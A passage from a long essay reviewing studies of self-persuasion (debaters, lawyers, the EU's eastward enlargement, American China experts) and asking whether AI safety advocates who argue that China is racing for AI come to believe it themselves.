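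An experiment in Munich came closer to isolating self-deception because participants had no information to search through. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, who reported it in 2019, gave 288 people an intelligence test. They told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Then they asked everyone to estimate the probability that they had scored in the top two of a group of four. Participants earned more, on average, by answering honestly, and nobody they would meet would see their answer.

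Those who expected to persuade gave an average of 62.0%, and the others gave 57.8%. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually pessimistic person in the second group. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with another 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. People had become more confident before speaking to anyone, because they would soon have to be convincing. They could still have searched their memories selectively, recalling the puzzles they had solved and forgetting the ones they had guessed.

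The economists also tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. Before the meetings, they gave each persuader a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so that luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. A rise of one percentage point in private confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about a third of a point. Only part of this effect came from what people said, since confident people also seemed more convincing in their manner. So belief can be useful to a persuader, as the theory of self-deception requires. However, these results concern people's opinions of themselves, and many people like to think well of themselves even when they have no one to persuade.

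Zhang and Rand make the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations, by comparing persuaders with summarisers. They conclude that people can talk themselves into a position without deceiving themselves.

A study of self-persuasion in AI safety organisations could compare the staff who meet senators with colleagues in the same office who work on an unrelated subject, such as AI and biological weapons. This would be better than comparing them with all the staff who don't meet senators, because some of those staff may work on China too. A researcher who compiles the office's file on Chinese AI reads the same one-sided material as the lobbyist who uses it. If both became more hawkish by the same amount, comparing them would show no difference, even though the China argument may have changed them both.

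### From an hour in a laboratory to a year in an office

No one in these experiments argued for one side for months, so the results don't show whether the effect on an advocate would build up, level off or wear away over a year of briefings. If every short essay moved a student by half a point, 14 essays would take the student from firm opposition to complete support, which is hard to believe. People probably find the most persuasive arguments early and then repeat themselves, but a lobbyist keeps meeting new arguments and new colleagues.

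Advocates also differ from the subjects of these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken self-persuasion. An advocate's career may depend on being convincing, which gives her more reason to believe her own case than a bonus of a few euros would. She rarely loses money if she is wrong about Beijing, whereas the students in Munich lost money, on average, by misreporting their beliefs. But she knows far more about AI than most students know about university finances, and she may have old friends who tell her she is wrong, while in most of these experiments nobody argued back.

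Publication bias probably inflates many of the older results, and may be one reason Schwardmann and colleagues found smaller effects among competitive debaters. It is less of a worry for the replication, which was preregistered and reported that its main prediction had failed. Its estimate for the essay itself, about 0.3 standard deviations, is the most trustworthy figure here for the effect of arguing against one's own opinion.

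Experimenters also assign participants a side to argue, while most advocates choose their jobs. People who agree to make the China argument may already find it fairly plausible, which leaves less room for their beliefs to change. Those who find it repugnant will probably turn the job down, so researchers can't observe how much making the argument might have changed their beliefs.

Self-persuasion also changes some kinds of belief more than others. The students in the lawsuit experiment were guessing at a fact from mixed evidence, much as an advocate does when she estimates whether China is racing, and their guesses changed a lot. The students who wrote about fees were judging a policy they disliked, and most still disliked it afterward, though less strongly. By analogy, an advocate who makes the China argument might become noticeably surer that China is racing but still oppose an American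 race.

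## Field studies of debaters and lawyers

Competitive debaters and lawyers are more like policy advocates than any other people researchers have randomly assigned to argue a side. They have practice at persuading people and a reason to do it well, while students who write a five-minute essay for a psychologist have little of either. Debaters and lawyers also often argue for a side that somebody else picked.

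### Four debating tournaments

Schwardmann and colleagues studied four international debating tournaments, two held in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two that organisers in Amsterdam and London ran online during the pandemic. In total, 473 debaters from 58 countries completed 4,854 surveys about 19 motions, on subjects such as breaking up technology companies and funding geoengineering. Most were students, with an average age of about 21 and more than two years of debating experience. Some debaters go on to politics, including Boris Johnson and Michael Gove, who were both presidents of the Oxford Union.

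In each round, the organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned two teams to propose it and two to oppose it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, and then debated for an hour. They answered surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after each debate but before hearing the result. Everyone knew the sides were random, so nobody could take an assignment as a hint that the position was right.

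The surveys measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, when its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good.
- **Confidence.** Debaters estimated how likely it was that the proposing side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. The question left out their own debate, so that their opinion of their own skill would not affect the answer.
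- **Charity allocations.** Debaters divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one whose cause suited one side of the motion.

Accurate answers to the first two questions improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. If r is the probability the debater reported, in per cent, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, the chance of winning was:

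1 − (R − r/100)²

Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. If she reports 70, her chance of winning is 91% if the statement is true and 51% if it is false, or 79% on average. If she reports 90 to make her case look stronger, the average falls to 75%. She does best by reporting what she believes, so team loyalty probably doesn't explain differences between the two sides.

### How far the two sides moved apart

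At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the debaters who would later propose and oppose them had the same factual beliefs on average. Their average beliefs diverged after only fifteen minutes of preparation.

| Outcome | Gap after preparation | The same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
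| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points (online only, up from 6.9) |
| Charity allocation (nine steps) | 0.1 of a step, not significant | 0.05 | 0.2 of a step |

The evidence on charities is weak. In 2019, with data from only the first two tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues reported that debaters had become more willing to give to causes on their own side. The effect did not appear before the debate in the online tournaments, perhaps because debaters were in a hurry and the charity question came last and was the most complicated. Across all four tournaments, the effect was statistically significant only after the debate.

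The gaps in the first two outcomes are about a quarter of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, the median debater on the proposing side would be at about the 60th percentile of the opposing side. But this gap combines the shifts of two groups arguing in opposite directions. If both sides moved equally far, each shifted by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which would move a median person only to the 55th percentile. The judges at the online tournaments, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between the two sides' averages.

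By that calculation, the debaters moved less than half as far as the students who wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, who shifted by 0.31 standard deviations relative to a neutral group. Each side's factual beliefs moved by three or four percentage points. If an advocate who saw a 30% chance that China is racing for superintelligence moved as far as the debaters did, they would end up at about 34%.

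Schwardmann and colleagues also compared their results with seven laboratory studies. Their average effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about 21% of the laboratory average of 0.87. Without the weak charity result, it would be about 28%. They suspect that the gap reflects publication bias and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people's views are easy to change. Other researchers who repeated Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiment found about half the original effect.

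Being randomly assigned a side influenced debaters' factual beliefs more than their politics did. Those who had to propose a motion were 7.2 points more favourable to the proposing side, while those whose left-wing or right-wing views suited that side were 4.6 points more favourable to it than others. Politics mattered more for the charities. This sample probably understates political division, since only about a quarter of the debaters placed themselves in the centre or on the right.

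The gap in factual beliefs also varied widely between motions. It was more than three times the average for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and almost zero for a few others. For one motion, the gap was about average in size but in the opposite direction. A motion about China and AI could have fallen anywhere in that range.

### Opponents, money and experience

An hour of argument with capable opponents did not clearly reduce the gaps. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about two points and the other two widened slightly, but these changes could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a halving of the factual gap. The debaters did seem to listen to their opponents, since the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the online tournaments.

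The debates shrank the gap between left-wing and right-wing debaters' factual beliefs from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many had just argued against their own politics, so the debate had not reinforced their political views. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people keep having to argue for their side. Some disagreement also lasts without repeated arguing. On the second day of the online tournaments, the effect of arguing a side on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as just after the debates, even though debaters had argued about at least one unrelated subject in the meantime.

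Offering more money for accuracy did not clearly help either. The online tournaments randomly set the prize at €5 or €50, and the gap in factual beliefs was about the same for both. The gap in confidence was 9 points with the small prize and 5 with the large one. This difference was not statistically significant, but high stakes may still make people somewhat more careful in judging how strong their case is.

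Experienced debaters showed less drift in their factual beliefs, but not in their confidence. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among those with more years of debating than the median, compared with 10 among the rest. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. Debaters with more past successes showed a similar pattern. Experienced debaters may have learned to keep facts separate from advocacy, or people who are good at that may be more likely to keep debating.

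The judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, expected self-persuasion. They predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8, and their prediction about confidence was within a point of the actual result. So arguing for a side can still affect members of a community that knows it changes what people think.

Debaters' beliefs also shifted even though they knew their side had been assigned at random. That gave them a clearer external reason for what they said than most advocates who use the China argument tactically have.

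### One-sided preparation and better scores

After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters had on average thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the drift in factual beliefs, 44% of the drift in confidence and 58% of the small drift in charity allocations. These estimates are rough, because another factor, such as a wish to win, could have affected both the arguments debaters thought of and what they believed.

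The results partly support the idea that people neglect arguments they haven't come across. Having more arguments for a motion is a natural reason to expect its supporters to win, but a poor reason to change one's estimate of a survey result, which may be why it explained so little of the drift in debaters' factual beliefs. Debaters may simply have wanted convenient facts to be true.

Believing in their side also seemed to help debaters win. Judges gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs matched the side they had to argue. This was true even of beliefs measured at the start of the tournament, when only luck determined whether those beliefs would match the side they were given. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the correlations fell short of statistical significance.

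Law students showed the opposite pattern. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students at four American law schools after moot-court contests, in which students argue a real or invented case before mock judges. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had represented. But the most overconfident students did worse, according to their legal writing instructors.

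Perhaps confidence helps in a speech prepared in 15 minutes, while a written legal argument suffers if its author cannot see its flaws. Weaker students may also be both overconfident and bad at advocacy, without one causing the other. An advocate in Washington both speaks to officials and writes for their expert staff, so it is unclear whether believing her own case would make her better at her job.

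### Forty minutes, five days and thirty hours

Debaters spend at most an afternoon on a motion. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports that the moot-court students had typically spent more than 30 hours on their case over several weeks. Their sides appear to have been assigned effectively at random at three of the four schools.

Holger Spamann wanted to know how quickly such a bias appears. In six semesters of teaching corporate law, he had his students act out a Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one played a judge. Afterwards, 391 students answered an anonymous survey about who would win. Half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the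 defendant and 40% of the judges.

Most of the students had learned their role about 40 minutes earlier. Those in the first semester had known theirs for five days, and the gap between the two sides was almost exactly the same. This suggests that most of the bias appears quickly and then levels off. But Spamann did not randomly assign the extra time, and only 75 students got it, so he could easily have missed a moderate increase.

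In the last two semesters, a randomly chosen half of the students first read a reminder that they had been acting as advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder made no detectable difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Spamann also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. If self-persuasion is similarly concentrated among policy advocates, a small average change in an organisation could come from a few people changing their minds a great deal.

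### Lawyers who had not yet argued anything

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reported ten experiments with 3,104 people. In the first, participants read about Harrison, a finance executive accused of embezzling $1.5 million, and learned for certain whether he had done it. The researchers then assigned them to defend or prosecute him in a simple computer game, scoring points by quickly removing the word "guilty" or "innocent" from the screen. Participants also read about good and bad things he had done, such as saving a drowning boy or stealing a bicycle, and said which reflected his true self.

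Defenders thought that 77% of the man's good deeds and 33% of his bad deeds reflected his true self. Prosecutors thought that just under half of his good deeds and 69% of his bad deeds did. In a later experiment, people who learned the rules of the game but knew they would never play it attributed 70% of his bad deeds to his true self, compared with 58% for people who expected to defend him. So expecting to take a side affected people's judgments, beyond any effect of reading about the role.

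Another experiment shows that this can affect how people act. Participants expected to make an advertisement for or against a player in an election game. Before making it, they could add up to five cents to the player's earnings for each honest answer in an earlier quiz, and take away up to five cents for each dishonest one. Those expecting to campaign for the player gave larger rewards than punishments, and those expecting to campaign against the player did the reverse.

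The last two experiments each involved 200 practising lawyers, who imagined representing one side in a dispute over trade secrets. Those representing the accused man thought better of his character than those representing the company suing him. Among other lawyers, who could win $200 for correctly judging whether he was liable, this difference was about 40% smaller on one measure and more than 50% smaller on another, but it did not disappear.

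Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and that advocates cannot control it. That may be too strong, since they mostly measured first impressions of a stranger, and nobody had days to reconsider. But the lawyers had not argued for anything or looked for one-sided evidence, so the result is hard to explain by a clash between their words and beliefs or by a one-sided search. Merely having a side seems to have been enough to bias them. An AI safety advocate's beliefs could therefore start to drift somewhat on the day she accepts a job making the China argument.

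### From debaters to policy advocates

Self-persuasion probably affects policy advocates more than it affects debaters, mainly because advocates argue for the same side for years and have much more to gain by believing it. The size of this difference is a guess. Schwardmann and colleagues say the effect of long-lasting reasons to persuade still needs to be measured, and they describe any extension of their results to politics as partly speculative.

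Advocates' years of repetition push towards more drift in their beliefs, though perhaps more by making the change last than by making it grow. Spamann's students were no more biased after five days than after 40 minutes. Debaters also get regular practice at seeing the other case because they switch sides from round to round, whereas an advocate who tells congressional offices that China is racing never has to argue that it isn't.

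Unlike debaters who are randomly assigned a side, advocates mostly choose theirs, which has opposing effects on how much their beliefs shift. Those who already believed the China argument have less room to move toward it. But an advocate whose respected employer adopts the argument may reasonably take that as some evidence that it is right, which a random assignment doesn't provide.

Self-persuasion is also harder to measure when people choose which side to argue. Spamann cites research in which working lawyers overestimated their chances in their own cases, but notes that lawyers partly choose which side they work for. Safety advocates can also choose whether to make the China argument, so comparing those who make it with those who don't would probably exaggerate its effect on their beliefs.

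Advocates' careers depend on being persuasive, and they rarely suffer for being wrong about China, so their incentives push their beliefs further towards the case they argue. Schwardmann and colleagues mention research on financial advisers who put their own money into the same underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. Years of experience and the cost to their own finances did not stop them, although people who already liked those funds may have been more willing to sell them.

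Expertise should reduce drift, but perhaps not by much. The debaters were often guessing at statistics they had never seen, while a specialist may know what Chinese officials have said and how many chips Chinese companies have. However, experienced debaters had practised arguing both sides, and practice at arguing only one may not help as much. Research by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others found that lawyers do not get better at predicting case outcomes over their careers, according to UCI News.

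Time to reflect tends to reduce drift if advocates use it to look for evidence against their position, and to increase drift if they use it to collect more material for the next briefing. Resolving to be neutral is unlikely to help much, since Spamann's reminder did little. More demanding exercises have worked better. Listing the weaknesses of their own case helped the students in the lawsuit experiments, and Spamann describes another study that removed the bias by having people estimate the parts of a probability calculation separately and then showing them the result.

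An advocate could try a simple version of this. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that China's leaders want to build superintelligence before America does and, if they do, a 50% chance that they have committed the resources to try. The probability that China is racing in this sense is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If she has been telling people that China is almost certainly racing, she has to work out which of the two numbers she disagrees with.

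Colleagues who object should also reduce drift, but the debates show that hearing the other side is not always enough. Debaters were trying to win, though, and people trying to reach agreement may learn more from each other. In Jeklic's *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (2023), a study of 166 people acting as legal advisers, claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did. Techniques such as considering the other party's perspective reduced the bias but did not remove it.

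The ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* reports that researchers who surveyed lawyers about their predictions recommended that firms use case meetings to get independent opinions. The researchers added that many of the most overconfident lawyers would be senior partners, who may not usually ask for feedback. AI safety organisations may have a similar problem if junior staff are least willing to contradict the people who testify and brief officials most often.

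## Earlier movements and experts who adopted security language

Experiments on self-persuasion last an hour or an afternoon. Historical and interview studies follow politicians, officials and experts for years, which is closer to an advocate's career in Washington. But hardly anyone asked these people, privately and more than once, what they believed, so scholars usually have to infer it from speeches, memoirs and decisions.

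### Germany before 1914

*Myths of Empire* (Snyder, 1991) compares Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why great powers sometimes expand until they ruin themselves. Snyder argues that expansion starts with groups, such as a navy or an industry, that would each gain from one part of it. None can get its way alone, so they form a coalition and support one another's projects. They then tell the public that the whole package will make the country safer.

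In Germany before the First World War, heavy industry and the navy wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain; landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia; and the army wanted a plan for a quick offensive war, which threatened France. Each group might have accepted making one new enemy to get what it wanted, but together they made enemies of all three countries.

Snyder adds that the people who promoted these strategic arguments often "came to believe them", as did the wider population. Political scientists call this blowback. They also use the word for cases where leaders don't believe a story but are trapped by it because the public and their rivals do. German officials had encouraged nationalist associations to campaign for the fleet, and some of these associations later attacked the government for being too timid. A minister could have given in to this pressure without changing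 his own views.

Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a blog post that explains Snyder's theory, does not distinguish between believing one's own rhetoric and being trapped by it. It describes talk that is "instrumental at first" but that people start to believe if they say it long enough, until the elite is trapped. The difference matters a great deal for AI safety advocates, because a trapped advocate could return to her old position if the political pressure eased, while one who had come to believe the China argument would not want to.

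Fareed Zakaria objected in a 1992 review essay that Snyder looked to domestic politics to explain expansion and gave too little weight to pressures from abroad. By 1914, for example, Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and German generals expected that within a few years it would be too strong to defeat. A general who said that Germany was in danger may have believed it because he had been saying so for a decade, or because he had seen evidence of Russia's military buildup.

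Historians study Germany's leaders closely partly because their policy ended in catastrophe. If a lobby exaggerated a threat, got its ships and then lost interest, few people would write books about it. Snyder included countries that overreached less, and the comparison helps explain why some powers expand more than others, but not how often people who exaggerate a threat end up believing in it.

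### Promises to Eastern Europe

The European Union's eastward expansion is a clearer case of people being bound by rhetoric that had not persuaded them, though the rhetoric was about shared values rather than security. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why the EU opened membership talks with five formerly communist countries in 1998 even though most of its members had not wanted to.

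In the early 1990s only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment to let these countries in. The others had material reasons to delay. Farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions took up about 80% of the common budget, and the applicants were poor and agricultural. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose money. France feared that new members would side with Germany.

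The applicants had little to bargain with. Most did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, while they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' trade, on average. The first agreements, signed in December 1991, reflected this imbalance. They offered closer trade without promising membership, and they protected western producers in the industries where the east was competitive.

The applicants and their supporters then began to quote western Europe's words back to it. The Community's founding treaty allowed any European state to apply. During the Cold War, western leaders had regularly spoken of a united continent, which required nothing of them while Soviet power made it impossible. Margaret Thatcher said that Europeans could not call these countries part of Europe and then say that "our European Community Club is so exclusive that we won't admit them". Jacques Delors, who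 headed the European Commission, mocked governments for making fine speeches on Sunday and opposing trade concessions on Monday.

Reluctant governments could not easily reply without admitting they had never meant what they said. So they agreed to a series of small steps, most of which required little of them at the time, and each step made the next harder to refuse. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment.

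His evidence that the governments' preferences stayed the same is that, at summit after summit, leaders hardly discussed the goal of membership but argued hard over minor trade concessions. According to a memoir by one of his advisers, the French president François Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting. In 1991 France signed treaties that supported membership for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but it kept obstructing any official commitment by the Community. Dissonance theory would allow Mitterrand to relieve his discomfort by changing his mind, but he seems to have relieved it by changing his official position instead.

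Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence of the psychological effects of these arguments. His main sign that entrapment worked is that opponents stopped objecting in public, but people also stop objecting when they are persuaded. The continued haggling makes persuasion a less likely explanation, though a government can sincerely accept a goal and still try to make others pay for it.

An AI safety advocate could get caught in a similar way. Suppose she wants a Senate committee to support chip controls, so she tells it that a Chinese lead in AI would be a disaster. A senator then asks her to endorse a crash programme to build AGI first. To refuse, she has to explain that speed is itself dangerous, which she left out of her testimony. If she goes along and only asks for more safety testing, outsiders will probably think she now believes in racing. Schimmelfennig's case suggests judging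 her beliefs by what she bargains for. Someone who accepts the programme but keeps trying to slow it down has probably not changed her mind.

Entrapment may affect people differently depending on their initial views. According to The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, the EU's rhetoric in the recent debate about admitting Ukraine has deepened the commitment of those who already leaned towards enlargement without converting sceptics. If the same is true in Washington, advocates who were already somewhat worried about China are more likely to harden their views than those who thought the race was a myth.

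### How America's China experts turned from engagement to competition

From the 1970s until about 2017, most of Washington's leading China experts supported engagement, the policy of cooperating with China in the hope of drawing it into a US-led international order. The Trump administration replaced engagement with "strategic competition", which President Biden kept. The sociologist David McCourt interviewed more than 170 experts on China and Russia for his book *The End of Engagement* (2024). His earlier article, *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making* (2022), draws on 134 interviews with people in the American China field.

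McCourt describes a struggle over who counts as a China expert. Under the policy of engagement, experts gained standing by speaking Chinese, spending years in the country, knowing people there and giving "nuanced" judgements. Their critics more often came from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and had long felt that the established experts looked down on them. A retired intelligence officer recalled that before 2012 engagement's supporters "ridiculed people like me".

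Trump's election reversed these advantages. The new officials distrusted close ties to China and wanted experts who would speak plainly about the threat. The main business groups, which had pushed for engagement since the 1990s, lost access to the White House. One prominent engager told McCourt that people who took a middle position were now "roadkill". Some engagers felt that their life's work was being thrown away.

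Much of the change came from what McCourt, in an interview with Liu and Zhang (2023), called a turnover "in the types of people" who staffed important positions. Trump appointed several strong critics of China, including the trade adviser Peter Navarro and the former journalist Matthew Pottinger. Younger experts had also entered the field. McCourt's *The Changing U.S. China Watching Community and the Demise of Engagement* (2022) reports that older specialists remembered China as a poor country that was opening up, while people who started later had only known it as a powerful one. But many of the younger experts also worried about climate change and hostility towards Asian Americans, so they were not simply more hawkish.

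McCourt names the journalist Orville Schell, the legal scholar Jerome Cohen and the historian Odd Arne Westad as other experts who did shift markedly towards engagement's critics. An analyst at a think tank that had long warned about China's armed forces said the think tank had not changed its position and "the rest of the community" had come to it. In *Understanding Paradigm Shifts in US Foreign Policy* (2025), a review of the book for Russia Matters, Peter Rutland writes that most experts abandon their old positions once a new way of framing policy is established, and scramble for acceptance by the new policy community.

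McCourt does not count how many experts changed their minds and how many lost influence to someone else, which would have required knowing the same people's private views before and after the shift. Replacement probably explains why policy changed so quickly in 2017, since a president can appoint new advisers in weeks. Replacement explains less well why the new approach outlasted Trump. Biden's chief adviser on Asia, Kurt Campbell, had worked on engagement under earlier presidents before he criticised it.

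Campbell's case shows how hard it can be to separate belief from ambition. In 2018 he and Ely Ratner published a well-known article arguing that America had got China wrong. A former State Department official told McCourt that they really supported engagement with China and had exaggerated because they needed "to position themselves politically". McCourt thinks they had both motives, and that experts rarely hold ideas purely out of conviction or purely for advantage. Both later got senior jobs in the Biden administration, as one would expect whether or not they were sincere.

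Two reports by a task force of China experts show how a group can become more hawkish without its members changing their views. The first, in February 2017, called for more firmness but still defended engagement. Twelve participants signed it and six declined, including the former ambassador J. Stapleton Roy. Some of the original participants stayed out of the second report, in 2019, which called for a "course correction". One of them explained that at some point "you're too far away from the group" to sign. A reader who compared only the two reports might think the same experts had all changed their minds.

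Rutland and other critics doubt that the experts mattered as much as McCourt suggests. Messingschlager, another reviewer, points out that a study based on interviews with experts may overestimate their influence. Rutland adds that anonymous interviewees can exaggerate unchecked. One interviewee told McCourt that a former ambassador to Moscow spoke bad Russian, which Rutland says is untrue.

The most serious rival explanation is that China changed. LSE USAPP's review (2025) of a book by the political scientist David Shambaugh describes how the case for engagement "evaporated" as China became more repressive at home and more assertive abroad. McCourt's answer to such arguments is that earlier crises, such as the one over Taiwan in 1996, did not make Washington rethink its policy. But experts can reasonably keep their views after one crisis and change them after several. By 2018 they had seen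 China build military bases on artificial islands and Xi Jinping abolish presidential term limits. Many of those who became more hawkish had good reasons to, though they also had career reasons to change their views when they did.

### Experts who sound more hawkish than they are

In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) came closer to measuring what foreign-policy experts privately think. They surveyed 495 people, mostly from American think tanks, in the summer and autumn of 2023, and interviewed 55 people in the field. Half of the survey respondents had to type their names at the start, and the others answered anonymously. If experts exaggerate their hawkishness to protect their reputations, those who gave their names should sound tougher on China.

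Overall, survey respondents who gave their names did not sound more hawkish on China than those who remained anonymous. But 22% of respondents (108 people) said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more confrontational ones. Within this group, those who gave their names did sound more hawkish.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first. Cerny and Truex predicted before the survey that having to give a name would make the whole sample more hawkish, and that prediction failed. If the 108 people were split evenly, each group had only 54. Respondents also answered the question about pressure at the end, so having to give a name could have affected who reported feeling pressure. Only about 6% of the people contacted completed the survey.

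Interviewees described a habit that Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. Experts use the language of threat because it makes their recommendations more persuasive, whether or not they share the outlook behind it. One interviewee called the result "hawkflation," meaning that people seem more hawkish than they are, especially to those who don't know them well. Other experts censored themselves in public, and some left the field.

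Safety advocates who talk about China to win support for chip controls are doing much the same thing. The interviews suggest that experts can do this without losing sight of what they think, at least for a time. But Cerny and Truex spoke to people who knew they were mirroring. Anyone who began by mirroring and came to believe the argument would probably have called it a sincere opinion. Selection may also play a part, since those who leave because they dislike the pressure are probably less hawkish than those who stay.

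### Campaigners on human rights and AIDS

Human-rights campaigners were among the earliest critics of engagement with China. When Congress agreed to normal trade with China in 2000, it set up a commission to monitor human rights there, along with the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which later called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Both gave engagement's critics a respectable forum. After 2017 the campaigners found themselves on the same side as military hawks and opponents of Chinese trade practices. One campaigner, not a natural Trump supporter, told McCourt they were "thrilled" with the president's China policy "on its own terms".

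There is no sign that this campaigner's views had changed. The government had moved towards a position that human-rights groups had held for decades, mostly for different reasons. A safety advocate who has always wanted chip controls and now finds hawks voting for them may be in the same situation.

AIDS campaigners adopted security language more deliberately. Around 2000, many of them, along with sympathetic officials, argued that the epidemic could weaken armies and destabilise states. In January 2000, the UN Security Council held its first debate on a health issue, AIDS in Africa. In July it passed a resolution, much of it about peacekeeping troops.

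In 2006 the political scientist Stefan Elbe argued that describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat could bring attention and money. But it could also shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which might override the rights of people with HIV, and lead governments to treat soldiers and elites first. Daniel Deudney had similarly warned environmentalists in 1990 that national-security thinking, with its focus on enemies and borders, was poorly suited to pollution that was unintentional and crossed borders.

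The largest AIDS programme mostly avoided the outcome Elbe feared. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years, and the programme later paid to treat millions of civilians. Bush presented it to Congress as "a work of mercy", though his administration also regarded AIDS as a security problem. Spending rose and the vocabulary changed for a while, but it is hard to say how much the new vocabulary caused the increase.

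Elbe was writing about policy and did not measure whether campaigners who talked about armies came to care more about armies than about patients. If they did, it had little visible effect on their later demands, which were mainly for cheaper drugs and wider treatment. Campaigners could also count how many people were getting treatment, and many had HIV themselves or worked with people who did. AI safety advocates have no similar daily reminder of why they started, because the catastrophe they want to prevent has not happened.

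## What people inside AI safety report about their colleagues

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The call dismayed many effective altruists, and some wondered whether their own movement had helped cause it. The argument that followed produced the most direct testimony about what safety advocates in Washington believe.

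Much of this discussion took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread Ben West started. West wrote that he used to find it "a bit silly and self important" to worry that talking about powerful AI might trigger an arms race, because defence leaders obviously wouldn't listen. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay made him reconsider. Others in the thread disagreed about how many of their colleagues wanted a race.

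### What Oliver Habryka said, and how sure he was

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He doubted a claim in the thread that nearly everyone in AI safety opposed an arms race. He had heard that a substantial part of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been quite hawkish for years, and that several of its leaders "basically agreed with the China part" of Aschenbrenner's essay.

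Habryka said this was mostly rumour, gave it about a 50% chance of being true, and said readers should take it with "a double-dose of salt". He added that someone can be very concerned about China without wanting a Manhattan Project. He said he would love Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky or Jason Matheny, who had all led work at Open Philanthropy or groups it funded, to clarify their positions.

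Later in the thread he wrote that people had "mostly adopted" the hawkish views after spending a lot of time in Washington, so the views were less common among effective altruists elsewhere. His best explanation was that seeming pro-China is very damaging for anyone who works on AI governance, and that it is especially hard to say in Washington both that AI will be extremely powerful and that America need not hurry to beat China to it. "But I am not sure", he added. He also thought that some arguments for beating China were respectable, though most assumed that it would be fairly easy to make AI systems do what people intend.

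If Habryka is right, pressure from new colleagues did more to bring people around to the China argument than self-persuasion did. He did not suggest that they had convinced themselves by making the argument to senators, and on his account a researcher who never met a senator would have had much the same reason to change.

Habryka wrote that people "started adopting those stances", which could mean that they changed their beliefs or only what they said. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an essay critical of the movement, quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that many people in other organisations agree with it privately but give "the watered-down version of the message" in public. The institute was talking about warnings about AI in general, though, and Habryka said elsewhere in the thread that most of the hawkish policy people sincerely feared Chinese-controlled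 AI.

Habryka did not name anyone whose views had changed, and he gave no dates or numbers. He may have known more about private conversations than he could repeat. But readers can't check his impression, and he did not ask anyone to treat it as more than that.

### Colleagues who remembered it differently

A commenter called Dicentra remembered things differently from Habryka. Dicentra wrote that CSET, the think tank Open Philanthropy had funded, was known for being "very anti-escalatory towards China". Effective altruists had helped with its early research on exaggerated claims about Chinese AI, Dicentra said, partly because they thought false fears among security officials made an arms race more likely.

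Dicentra was less sure how to classify the export controls. Some supporters saw it as an advantage that the controls set China back without bringing America closer to AGI. Habryka considered the controls "a pretty central example of hawkishness". Dicentra and Habryka may therefore have been describing some of the same people. An advocate who wanted to slow China but not speed up America would be a hawk by Habryka's standard, but would not have changed their mind about racing.

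The same dispute came up in a companion thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, where one commenter argued that export controls are a declaration of hostility, and that policy people who support them must therefore find an arms race acceptable. This does not follow, because a supporter could misjudge how China will react, or accept a somewhat higher risk of a race to slow China down.

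In West's thread, Habryka offered Dicentra evidence for both sides. He was grateful that Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had written a lot to dispel hawkishness towards China. But he also wrote that many people who worried about existential risk had expressed very hawkish opinions at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas. A security conference probably attracts more hawks than most gatherings, and some attendees may have tailored what they said to the audience.

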